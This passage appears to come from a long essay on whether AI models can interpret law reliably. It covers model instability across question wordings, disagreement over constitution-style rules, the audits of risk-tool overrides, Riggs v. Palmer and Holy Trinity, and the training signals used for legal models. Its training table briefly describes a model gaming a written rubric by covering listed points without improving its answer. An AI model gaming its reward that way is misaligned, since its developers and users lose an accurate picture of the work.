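Running a language model many times and taking its most common answer raises the same problem. If the model's answer is that the ambulance broke the law in 60% of runs, that will almost always be the majority answer over a large number of runs. The procedure makes the result more consistent, but it improves accuracy only if the more common answer is right.

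### How stable language models are

Researchers have found that some language models are very unreliable interpreters. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, a car's navigation system breaks in an accident, and the policy covers "accessories". The model had to say whether the policyholder was covered, based on how ordinary English speakers would understand that word.

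Purushothama and colleagues asked each question in nine ways. They reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the policyholder was not covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offered lettered options in both orders. A perfectly reliable model would have given the same legal answer each time. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and story, the model gave each answer at least once across the nine versions.

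That figure slightly overstates the models' inconsistency, because one different answer out of nine counts as inconsistent. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 stories. Some wordings were also confusing, such as one asking whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered. Four wordings produced about two thirds of the minority answers, but even without them, the models gave the same answer to all the remaining wordings in only about a third of cases.

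Some models were uselessly consistent. When asked the plainest yes-or-no version of the question, one small Llama model answered "covered" for all 138 stories, and a larger one answered "not covered" for all of them.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with an earlier survey of how people answered the same insurance questions. GPT-4 did best, matching the majority of people in 83% of the stories with the plainest wording and a cut-off that the researchers fitted to the survey. Always answering "covered" would have matched them in 61%. The survey didn't test people on all nine wordings, so the comparison doesn't show that people are more stable than the models.

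The study tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The researchers mostly scored the first word of each reply, and they acknowledge that their results may underestimate what models can do.

Grimmelmann and colleagues found similar instability when they reran other people's demonstrations of AI interpretation. In one, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. In Arbel and Hoffman's original test, an OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but its successor favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When the successor's answer began with "the date of the" instead of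 "the", it favoured the second by 5 to 1.

Grimmelmann and colleagues then turned the question into multiple choice. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both gave option A a probability above 90%, regardless of which filing it named. Someone who asked each model only once would have seen two companies' models independently agree, and might have taken this as evidence about the contract.

In another test, they asked GPT-3.5 what landscaping means, then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. They varied the wording of the first question and ran each version 1,000 times. When they asked for the "ordinary meaning" of the word, the model answered yes to the trampoline question in 12% of runs and no in 8%, and was noncommittal in the rest. When they wrote "whats landscaping mean?", it answered yes in 7% and no in 42%. A judge and a contractor could have worded the same question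 differently and come away with different impressions of the law.

Even a fixed numerical method can involve hidden choices like these. Arbel and Hoffman had used the lists of numbers by which language models represent text to measure how closely a flood exclusion in an insurance policy resembled various natural and man-made disasters. Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the calculation with four reasonable combinations of technical settings. One supported the appeal court's ruling on the policy, one contradicted it, one was inconclusive, and one failed the method's own quality check.

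Most of these reruns used models from the GPT-3.5 era, so they are poor evidence about the models people use now. Newer models have been steadier in some legal tests. In *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 chose the law that the experimenters expected in every decision. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in only 11% of trials, though that is still a lot if only the order changed.

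*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared models with people on questions that have no demonstrably correct answer. Katz and Zamir collected about 50,000 decisions on short cases in which following a legal rule conflicted with doing justice between the parties. The decisions came from laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's.

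This is compatible with the studies of wording, because a model may give nearly the same answer each time a question is repeated and a different answer once someone rephrases it. Running one model repeatedly is also more like asking one judge again than asking many judges. If every court used the same model, drivers in the same situation would get more equal treatment than they get from different human judges, but any mistake the model made would affect all of them.

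In Katz and Zamir's experiments, the models' decisions depended heavily on their instructions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by what was just disregarded the legal rules, while people balanced the two. A court that used such a model could get very uniform decisions, but whoever wrote its instructions would have made much of the decision in advance.

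### Reducing disagreement

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure and reduce disagreement about the rules that AI developers write for their own systems. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models using a written "constitution". In one method, a model judges whether responses comply with a rule, and developers train on its judgments. If the rule is ambiguous, the training depends on how that model happens to read it.

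He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and took 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the chatbot had complied with a rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If P(y) is the share of the models that give answer y, the entropy for one conversation is:

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

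Entropy can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. With two possible answers, it is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split 4–1 and 0.97 if they split 3–2.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in over 85% of conversations. It is hard to say what this rule requires when, for example, a user asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe.

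He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell all five models to read the rule in the same way. They wrote 12 such instructions based on lawyers' principles of interpretation, including a narrow reading that resembles textualism and a broad one that resembles purposivism, and tested them on the five rules that had divided the models most. The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction. Some instructions reduced disagreement on one rule but not on another.

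The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model read each rule in the 12 ways, and another model proposed new wordings until the 12 readings mostly agreed. This worked remarkably well:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Must not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Must respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | Must not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
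| Must minimize overall threats to humanity | Must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The first revision shows how disagreement can fall because a rule has changed. A pasta recipe doesn't discourage torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it plainly complies with the revised one. He and his colleagues asked seven people whether the revisions changed the rules' meaning, and kept those that most of the seven thought made no substantial difference. They also tried penalising large edits, but still warn that a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended.

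The park ordinance has the same problem. The council could end the disagreement about ambulances, and bring the entropy close to zero, by adding either "including ambulances" or "except ambulances". That is an excellent reason for the council to amend the ordinance, since it is entitled to choose. But an official who has to apply the existing ordinance can't choose the better reading by asking which amendment would produce more agreement.

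### Construct validity

Psychologists often need to measure qualities for which they have no criterion. They can't check an anxiety test against a record of how anxious each patient really was, because no such record exists. Meehl, who did extensive work scoring clinicians against outcomes, also studied this problem. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2021) credits him and Lee Cronbach with an overarching framework for evaluating the scientific status of psychological tests. They set out its central idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

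A construct is a quality that we can't observe directly, such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl's method starts with a theory of how the construct relates to things we can observe. If a test measures anxiety, people should score higher just before surgery than a month later. Patients in treatment for panic attacks should score higher than their neighbours. Scores should rise and fall with other signs of anxiety, and shouldn't depend much on vocabulary. No single result is a definitive check, but a test that passes many different checks probably measures something close to anxiety.

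We could treat sound legal interpretation as a construct too, and work out what a sound interpreter should do when we change a case or ask about a related one:

| Test | What a sound interpreter should do |
|---|---|
| Change the parties' names or the order of the possible answers | Give the same answer |
| Add "except emergency vehicles" to the ordinance | Allow the ambulance |
| Ask about a delivery van and a pair of shoes | Exclude the van and allow the shoes |
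| Ask about a fire engine after the ambulance | Apply the same reasoning, or explain the difference |
| Require a textualist reading, then a purposivist one | Change the answer where the two methods conflict, and not elsewhere |
| Ask how confident it is | Be less confident where competent lawyers disagree |

These tests are harder to pass together than separately. An interpreter that always ruled that the vehicle ban applied would pass the first test but fail the second, because its answer would never change. An interpreter that invented a reason for each case might pass the first three but fail the fourth.

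Researchers have already run some of these tests. Arbel and Hoffman ran a version of the second when they rewrote contracts to favour the other side and found that the models' answers didn't shift enough. Grimmelmann and colleagues' multiple-choice question failed the first test badly. They rightly call robustness necessary but not sufficient.

One difficulty in applying the method to law is that we have to know which changes are irrelevant. The order of the answers obviously is, and so are the spouses' names in the divorce case. But suppose an interpreter allows the ambulance if the patient was dying and not if the patient had a sprained ankle. A purposivist may count this in the interpreter's favor for taking the patient's condition into account, while a textualist may count it against the interpreter for the same reason.

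The other difficulty is what to conclude from a failed test. Cronbach and Meehl recognised that if a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experimenter may have made a mistake. If scores on the anxiety test didn't rise before surgery, psychologists could look for other evidence, such as patients' heart rates. If an interpreter exempts an ambulance but not a private car taking someone to hospital, it may be inconsistent, or the two cases may differ in law, and we would have to interpret the ordinance to find out which.

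Construct validity can still rule out many bad interpreters without anyone having to mark answers to hard cases. It helps much less in choosing among the good ones. Cronbach and Meehl expected two tests of the same construct to give similar results, so two anxiety tests that often contradicted each other couldn't both be sound. But a careful textualist and a careful purposivist could each pass all six tests in the table and still give opposite answers about the ambulance.

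## Exceptions to legal rules, which are rare and disputed

A purposivist who lets an ambulance into the park despite a ban on vehicles claims that this case is different. Clinicians made the same claim about their patients, and Meehl had a way to test it. Recht quotes Meehl as writing that once a clinician turns a hunch about an unusual case into a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially." To do this, we list each time the clinician departs from the actuarial table, wait for the outcomes, and count how often the departures were right.

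The list has to be complete. Grove and Meehl complain that clinicians remember the cases in which they could have corrected a formula's mistake, but forget that anyone who overrides a formula will also, unless infallible, make some correct predictions wrong.

### Counting the overrides

Guay and Parent ran such an audit in 2018. They studied 3,646 Canadians who were on probation or had left custody. Assessors had rated these people with a standard risk tool and could change the tool's risk level if they thought it was wrong. They did so for 237 people, lowering the level for 144 and raising it for 93.

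Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues report in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020) that for these 237 people, the tool's original levels predicted reoffending better than the adjusted ones. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Guay and Parent also found that raising the level had different results from lowering it, so auditors should count the two separately.

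Cohen and his co-authors did a much larger audit, of 259,571 people under supervision by US federal probation officers. The officers' tool has 15 items and four risk levels. They overrode it for 27,480 people, almost always to a higher risk level. About half of these overrides followed a policy on certain groups, chiefly people convicted of sex offences, whom officers nearly always moved to the highest level. The other 13,228 were discretionary. The officer had to justify each of these and a supervisor had to approve it, so they are the closest thing in the data to claims of a broken leg.

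| | Low risk | Low to moderate | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at each of the tool's levels | 6,851 | 4,426 | 1,919 | 32 |
| Share of them arrested within two years | 7.4% | 20.6% | 29.3% | 18.8% |
| People at each level after the override | 175 | 5,169 | 3,731 | 4,153 |
| Share of them arrested within two years | 9.7% | 7.6% | 18.1% | 21.7% |

The tool separated these people better than the officers did. Its AUC for them was 0.67, and the officers' changes reduced it to 0.63. For all overrides, including the policy ones, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

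The officers' most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, cited in about a quarter of cases. The tool already takes substance abuse into account, so an officer who raises someone's level for that reason is counting it twice rather than adding a fact the tool omits.

Even this audit has a flaw, because people at a higher level get closer supervision, which may have prevented some crimes and made correct overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. But both sets describe the same people, so the two rates had to be equal whatever effect supervision had. That effect would have to be quite large to reverse the result, though, and other studies have found similar results. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight tools. Where researchers had analysed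 the overridden cases separately, the average AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it.

Overrides are also not always rare. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, found that youth workers in Québec changed the risk level the tool assigned to 32.5% of 597 young people, and that these changes did not improve its predictions.

Grove and Meehl explain why the professor's broken leg is a much better reason for an override than most reasons professionals give. The fact is practically certain, because anyone can see the cast. The link between the fact and the prediction is also practically certain, because everyone knows how a hip cast restricts movement. In most predictions of human behaviour, both are doubtful. In a dispute about a legal exception, the fact is often beyond doubt, and the whole argument is about the link.

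### Riggs v. Palmer

In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a sixteen-year-old in New York State, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property in a will and might have been about to change it. The will was valid, and New York's statutes on wills contained no exception for murderers. Two of the grandfather's daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting.

The state's highest court decided for the daughters in 1889. The opinion in New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* calls it inconceivable that the legislature meant its laws on the orderly transfer of property to benefit someone who had killed to get the property sooner. It compares the case to the commandment against working on the Sabbath, which does not forbid works of necessity or charity. It also relies on old common-law maxims, such as that nobody may acquire property by their own crime. According to the Historical Society of the New York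 Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Earl, who wrote the opinion, also had a precedent from 1886, when the US Supreme Court held that a man who insured another person's life and then murdered that person could not collect the money.

Two of the seven judges dissented. Judge Gray wrote that the legislature had set out exactly how a will could be made, changed or revoked, and had not included murder by an heir as a ground for changing or revoking one. He also argued that the criminal courts had already punished Elmer, and that taking away his inheritance would add a penalty no statute authorised.

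Nobody on the court doubted that Elmer had poisoned his grandfather. That fact was as certain as the broken leg in Grove and Meehl's example, but the judges disagreed about whether it changed what the law required.

Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, offers a way to state this disagreement exactly. The philosopher takes up Hart's remark that a rule ending in "unless…" is still a rule, even if nobody can list everything that might follow the "unless". Holton's solution is to add the same premise to every legal argument, which he calls "That's it". It means that no further facts and legal rules supersede the ones already in the argument. One rule supersedes another if it applies to a narrower set of cases and leads to an incompatible result. Elmer's argument would run like this:

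1. The will is valid and names Elmer.
2. If a valid will names someone, and That's it, that person inherits.
3. That's it.
4. So Elmer inherits.

The daughters could accept the first two steps and deny the third. On their view, New York law also contained a narrower rule under which an heir who murders the maker of a valid will does not inherit. Both arguments are logically valid, but Elmer's is sound only if the narrower rule was not part of New York law in 1882.

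Holton's account shows how a rule can bind people even though it has exceptions that nobody has listed. On this account, an auditor reviewing a judge's exception has to determine whether "That's it" was true, which requires interpreting the rest of the law. An auditor reviewing a probation officer's override can instead look up whether the person was arrested.

Later agreement with a decision might seem to be a substitute for an outcome to check it against. Since *Riggs*, many American states have passed statutes that stop killers from inheriting, and New York's courts still follow the decision. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) describes a man who was criminally responsible for his mother-in-law's death and stood to inherit her property through his wife, who had also died. The court applied the principle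 in *Riggs* and barred him from inheriting the property.

This is good evidence of what New York law is now, but much weaker evidence of what it was in 1889, because the later court was following the precedent that *Riggs* had set. The statutes in other states are also ambiguous evidence. A legislature may pass one because it thinks *Riggs* was right, or because it thinks that without a statute the murderer would inherit.

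Scholars disagree about what kind of decision *Riggs* was. Dworkin used it as a leading example of how principles belong to the law, so in his view the court found a valid exception. Someone closer to Hart could say that the law was unsettled and the court made a choice. Someone who agreed with Judge Gray would call the decision a mistake. If an interpreter given the same papers answered "Elmer inherits", an examiner would mark the answer wrong on the first view, acceptable on the second and right on the third.

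### Holy Trinity

The US Supreme Court made an equally famous exception three years later, in *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*. An 1885 statute made it illegal to help foreigners migrate to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and the government sued the church for the penalty.

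The Court held unanimously that the church had done nothing unlawful. It accepted that the statute's words covered a rector's work but held that the work was outside the statute's spirit. Congress had been worried about employers who brought in cheap unskilled workers from abroad, and the Court thought that legislators in a religious nation would not have meant to keep out ministers.

The best textual argument against the decision is that the statute listed its own exceptions, which covered actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not clergy. Holton traces this kind of argument to Cicero, who was defending the Roman citizenship of a man from Gades. Some of Rome's treaties with other peoples forbade granting them citizenship, but the treaty with Gades did not. Cicero argued that the express prohibitions proved a general rule that foreigners could become citizens. By the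 same reasoning, the exemption for singers suggests that the ban covered everyone Congress did not exempt. But Holton also quotes an English judge, Lord Kenyon, who warned in 1792 that anxious legislators sometimes add exceptions for cases the law would never have covered. The list is therefore weak evidence for the government if Congress added the exemptions out of similar anxiety.

Historical research has not ended the argument. The Court relied on a Senate committee's report, which said the committee would have preferred the words "manual labor" but left the bill unchanged to avoid delay. In a 1998 article, the law professor Adrian Vermeule argued that the Court had overlooked what happened next. The bill did not pass that session, and the Senate had time to make the change in the following session but did not. Carol Chomsky reexamined the historical record in a 2000 article and concluded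 that the Court had understood Congress correctly.

In 1891, before the Court ruled, Congress amended the statute to exempt ministers, but too late to apply to Warren's contract. Even an outcome like this, from the body that wrote the law, doesn't settle whether the original statute covered ministers. The amendment may have confirmed what Congress always meant, or it may have changed a law that did cover them. Congress's membership had also changed somewhat since 1885.

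### How many exceptions a test would need

Even if the correct answer to every case became known a month after the decision, testing whether an interpreter recognises valid exceptions would still be slow, because most cases are not exceptions. Nobody knows how many are, but if the figure were 1 in 100, a set of 1,000 cases would contain 10. An interpreter who recognised 7 of the 10 might have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, a range that includes both poor and excellent interpreters.

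Now remove the angel and use a panel of lawyers. Before relying on the panel, a tester would want to know that it does better than a coin toss on valid exceptions. Let p be the probability that the panel sides with the correct reading in such a case. By the usual approximation, the number of exceptions the tester needs is:

n = [1.96·√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84·√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a panel that was tossing a coin would have a 5% chance of seeming to do better or worse than chance. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the panel's skill if it has any. With p at 0.6, the top of the fraction is about 1.94 and the bottom is 0.01, so n is about 194. If 1 case in 100 is a valid exception, the tester has to go through about 19,400 cases to find 194 exceptions.

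| Panel's accuracy on valid exceptions | Exceptions needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 70% | 47 | 4,700 |
| 60% | 194 | 19,400 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 78,000 |
| 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The approximation is rough for the smallest samples. In the last row, the panel is no better than a coin toss, so a larger sample would not reveal any skill.

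These figures depend on the generous assumptions that each case has one right answer, which Hart would deny for some of them, that the panel is equally accurate in every case, and that its verdicts are independent. If 50 of the 194 exceptions are ambulances in parks, a panel that takes the same view of every ambulance will get all 50 right or all 50 wrong, so the tester learns little more from them than from one. The tester also has to include cases in which somebody claims an invalid exception. Otherwise a panel that accepted every proposed exception would get a perfect score.

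The least realistic assumption is that the tester knows which 194 cases are the valid exceptions. A tester who knew that could check the interpreters' answers directly. Without that knowledge, the panel's votes would look the same whether the panel was right 60% of the time or 40%.

A tester could shorten the search in two ways. The first is to look where exceptions are more common, such as in appeals. If 1 appeal in 5 involved a valid exception, 970 appeals would contain 194 of them. But people appeal mostly when the answer is in doubt, so the panel's accuracy would probably fall, and if it fell to 55%, the tester would need about 3,900 appeals. The second is to pool exceptions to many different rules, such as the ambulance, the murderer and the rector. Grove and Meehl argue similarly that each decisive fact about a patient may be rare, but all the rare facts together affect a good many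 people. The pooled result would average over parks, wills and immigration, though, and an interpreter might be good at one and bad at another.

Suppose the tester somehow establishes that the panel is right 60% of the time, and uses its verdicts to compare two interpreters. One judges 80% of valid exceptions correctly and the other 60%. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the better interpreter will agree with the panel on 56% of these exceptions and the worse one on 52%. The panel's errors have shrunk a gap of 20 points to 4. To detect the smaller gap with the same test and power, the tester would need roughly 2,200 valid exceptions, or 220,000 cases. If the panel were right half the time, both interpreters would agree with it 50% of the time, however much their accuracy differed.

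### Schauer on fallible officials

Some arguments for sticking to the rule do not depend on this evidence, and the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer set out several of them in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose but fits it imperfectly. The vehicle ban may exist to keep the park quiet, but it keeps out a silent electric cart and lets in a brass band. An official who admits the cart because it is quiet is applying the purpose directly, and the ban no longer affects the decision.

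Schauer accepts that rules produce some bad results, and that a perfect official would do better without rules. Real officials are hurried, biased or mistaken about which cases are special. A rule limits the damage they can do, but it also stops them from making some good decisions.

The argument for applying rules rigidly resembles Meehl's, and one version of it is the same argument. Suppose exceptions would be justified in 10 of 1,000 cases. An official who never makes an exception gets 10 cases wrong. An official who recognises 8 of the 10 but also makes 20 unjustified exceptions gets 22 wrong, so the rigid official does better. But if 40 exceptions would be justified, and the flexible official recognises 32 of them and again makes 20 unjustified ones, the rigid official gets 40 cases wrong and the flexible one 28. The case for rigidity therefore depends on how rare justified exceptions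 are and how often officials make unjustified ones. Measuring either requires knowing which exceptions were justified.

In Schauer's other version, a rule shifts power by moving the decision from the park official to the council. We may want this even if the official has excellent judgment, because the council answers to voters and the official does not. This argument doesn't depend on counting mistakes or on the ban being a good one. Nobody has tested the ban either. If a missing track record is a reason to distrust the official who makes an exception, it is equally a reason to distrust the councillors who wrote the rule and the judge who enforces it to the letter.

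Schauer treats rules as creating a strong presumption, which an official may set aside when the reasons against applying the rule are especially powerful. Grove and Meehl would similarly let clinicians override a formula occasionally, with a high threshold, if research showed that doing so in clear broken-leg cases improved accuracy. A clinic could adjust its threshold by counting how often its overrides were right and wrong, but a town that adopted Schauer's presumption would have to decide how strong to make it without such a count.

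### Vermeule on choosing under uncertainty

Vermeule's 2006 book *Judging under Uncertainty* starts from the lack of evidence about which method of legal interpretation works best. Judges must use some method, but nobody has shown which one produces the best results across a legal system, and the research needed to show it may never be done. Vermeule thinks theorists have mostly asked what an ideal judge would do, when they should ask what actual judges, with little time and limited skill, can do reliably.

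His answer draws on the theory of decisions under uncertainty. Searching through committee reports for a statute's purpose is certain to add to lawyers' fees and take up judges' time, but its benefit is unknown because judges may misread what they find. Vermeule thinks the Court got the history wrong in *Holy Trinity*, one of his main examples. When the benefits of two methods are equally unknown, it makes sense to choose the one that takes less time and money. Vermeule concludes that judges should follow a text that is clear and specific, leave legislative history alone, and defer to the responsible government agency when the text is unclear.

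When we don't know which method works better, choosing the one that takes less effort is reasonable if the possible mistakes are about equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose that wrongly excluding an ambulance does nine times as much harm as wrongly admitting one. An official who wants to minimise the expected harm should then admit the ambulance whenever the probability that it is a valid exception is above 10%, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. The threshold would be 50% if the harms were equal, and 90% if wrong exceptions were nine times as harmful, perhaps because every driver would start to claim an emergency.

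A person can do this calculation without knowing what the ordinance requires, but must estimate the harms and q. Two officials who are equally unsure what the same ordinance requires may therefore reasonably reach different thresholds. The argument supports whichever reading carries the smaller risk, which for some statutes will be the exception rather than the rule. Vermeule could reply that officials will calculate badly case by case, and that the choice should be made once for the whole system. He may be right, but that reply is another claim about how often officials make mistakes.

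Cost is a better argument when both sides can measure it. A court system could count the hours its judges spend on legislative history and measure how much longer trials last when lawyers may argue about purpose. If judges spend many hours on this work and still disagree as much as before, the town or the taxpayer has a good reason to stop paying for those hours.

Researchers can also test whether strict readings make the law more predictable, even without knowing which reading is correct. They could ask 100 drivers and lawyers to predict what an official will do in various cases, then compare the predictions with what the official does. Strict readings might not always be the more predictable ones. Most people probably expect an official to let an ambulance through the gate, and would be astonished if the driver were fined.

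Predictability also favors an exception once a court has accepted it. Before 1889, a New York lawyer who read only the statutes would have advised that Elmer could inherit. Since then, lawyers there have been able to tell clients that a killer cannot inherit from the victim, and the husband in the 2014 case had good reason to expect the result. A judge who now restored the literal rule to make the law more certain would upset more expectations than she protected.

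### Departures as a strength

The opposite view is that judges should make exceptions, and that an interpreter who never does is a bad one. Aristotle argued that laws are written in general terms that don't fit every case, so a judge should correct the law as the lawmaker would have if present. The majority in *Riggs v. Palmer* reasoned similarly.

Posner and Saran revived the argument after their experiment with the war crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o followed precedent and the federal judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant. The bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes their conclusion that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because human judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Posner and Saran grant in a post on the study (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that a strict rule-follower could be useful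 where emotion might cloud a judge's thinking, but they doubt that such cases are common.

One of their reasons is that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as law students had. They argue that unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals too. This argument is weak because it treats the professionals' seniority as proof that their departures were good. Judges seldom get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think people need to turn experience into skill. A probation officer with twenty years of overrides has more experience than a trainee, but nothing in the audits suggests that the overrides were helping.

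The experiment also varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, not how much harm the rule would do. Judges who respond to sympathy may be noticing that applying the law would be unjust, or they may be kinder to people they like. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes the newspaper's comment that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that perhaps these are the same thing. A further experiment could try to separate concern about injustice from favoritism by changing the harm the rule causes while keeping the defendant equally likeable, then doing the reverse. Judges whose departures from the rule are a strength should respond mainly to the harm. That result would support Posner and Saran, though it wouldn't show that any particular departure was legally correct. GPT-5 followed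 the law perfectly in the later choice-of-law experiment, but that can't replace this test because the case offered no good reason to depart from the law.

Counting judges' departures in real cases would be harder than counting the probation officers' overrides, because the officers recorded each override with its reason. A judge who wants to spare the ambulance driver can write that an ambulance is not a "vehicle" under the ordinance, and the opinion will then read as an ordinary application of the rule. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner described a gap between how courts publicly justify their decisions and how they actually make them, and an auditor will miss more exceptions where that gap is wider.

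If departures are good because they produce good results, though, researchers can sometimes measure the results. They could compare patient survival in towns that let ambulances through their parks and towns that don't. A large difference would give the strict towns a strong reason to change their ordinances. But it would show that the existing ordinances already contain an exception only under a theory, such as Greenberg's, in which the law depends partly on the moral consequences of what legislatures do. A textualist could accept the study's findings and still hold that the driver owed the fine.

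## What an AI interpreter could be trained on

Training an interpreter on a flawed answer key can teach it the key's errors, while testing it against the key only gives it the wrong score. Suppose a town has records of 1,000 rulings under the vehicle ban, and 50 of them wrongly let delivery vans into the park on Sundays. An interpreter that reads the ban correctly will score 95% against these records. If developers then train it on these records, it will learn to admit vans on Sundays, and its score will rise to 100%. If the 50 errors had followed no pattern, training would mostly have averaged them out.

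Developers of recent legal models often use reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a program or another model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's score r is then compared with the group's:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

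Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes eight opinions on the ambulance, six upholding the driver's fine and two cancelling it. If the correct outcome in the key is that the driver wins, the two opinions for the driver get an A of about 1.7 each and the other six get −0.6. If the correct outcome is that the fine stands, the six get 0.6 each and the two get −1.7. The formula works equally well with either key, and after enough rounds the model will nearly always write opinions that match the key used in training.

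### Six training signals

| Signal | Input | What training rewards | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating opinions | Case files and judges' opinions | Predicting the opinion's next word | The model copies courts' mistakes and their habits of justification |
| Matching rulings | The facts of decided cases | Reaching the court's result | The model gets the right result for the wrong reason |
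| Expert preferences | Pairs of answers to one question | Writing the answer that experts would choose | Polish wins, and the panel's majority view crowds out the rest |
| Written rubrics | A question and a list of points | Covering the points on the list | The model satisfies the list without improving the answer |
| Recovering hidden text | A document with a passage removed | Restoring the original words | The model favours usual terms and learns little about terms nobody wrote |
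| Agreement among models | Several models' answers | Giving the most common answer | A mistake that the models share counts as correct |

Expert preferences have the same weaknesses as persuasion when used as a test, and training on them adds another. Developers usually fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, each answer has a score R, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)). If 70% of lawyers prefer an opinion cancelling the ambulance driver's fine to one upholding it, the reward model will score the preferred opinion about 0.85 higher. An interpreter trained only to get the highest score will cancel the fine every time, even though 30% of the lawyers preferred the other opinion. Developers can limit this by penalising answers that the interpreter would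 have been unlikely to give before this training.

Rewarding models for agreeing with each other also pushes them toward a single reading, which lowers interpretive entropy (the measure of disagreement) whether or not that reading is right.

### Training on court decisions

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, started with imitation, using 2.73 million questions and answers from judicial documents. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning that connects each question to its answer. This reasoning was about four times as long as the answer, so ordinary training, which counts every token (a word or part of a word) equally, would have given the answer only about a fifth of the weight. Weighting the reasoning and the answer equally raised a small model's average score on a benchmark of real cases from 0.740 to 0.767.

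Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.779. The same model, Qwen3-8B, had scored 0.641 before any of this training, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 0.747. A small model can evidently learn a lot from decided cases, and in this study most of that learning came from imitation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, used several of the signals in turn. After training their models on Chinese legal texts and worked examples, they added five stages of reinforcement learning:

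1. Recite a statute from its name or article number. The reward is the overlap with the real text.
2. List the provisions that apply to a set of facts.
3. Answer multiple-choice questions with 16 options, to make guessing unprofitable.
4. Predict a court's judgment. A prison term or fine counts as correct if it is within 10% of the court's.
5. Draft documents such as indictments, which a rubric-based grader scores.

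These stages raised the largest model's score on China's legal qualification exam from 56.4 to 62.4, and its score on LexEval, a broader benchmark, from 68.3 to 71.2. GPT-5 scored 59.4 on the exam and 71.8 on LexEval.

The first stage trains the model to recover hidden text. After it, a model could recite the park ordinance perfectly without having learned anything about whether an ambulance may enter. The fourth stage makes a small allowance for judges' discretion. If a court imposed 30 months, a prediction of 33 earns the full reward and a prediction of 36 earns nothing, even if another judge would have imposed 36 on the same facts.

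Training only on difficult cases can also raise the share of wrong answers in the training data. *LegalEvolver* (2026) rewards a model for matching courts' statutes, charges and prison terms, and keeps the training cases that the model still finds difficult after several attempts. This saves effort, because a model learns little from cases it already gets right. But suppose that 20 of 1,000 rulings are mistaken and the model reads the law correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the courts'. It will disagree with about 98 of the 980 correct rulings and 18 of the 20 mistaken ones, so the share of mistaken rulings rises from 2% of the original cases to about 16% of the difficult ones.

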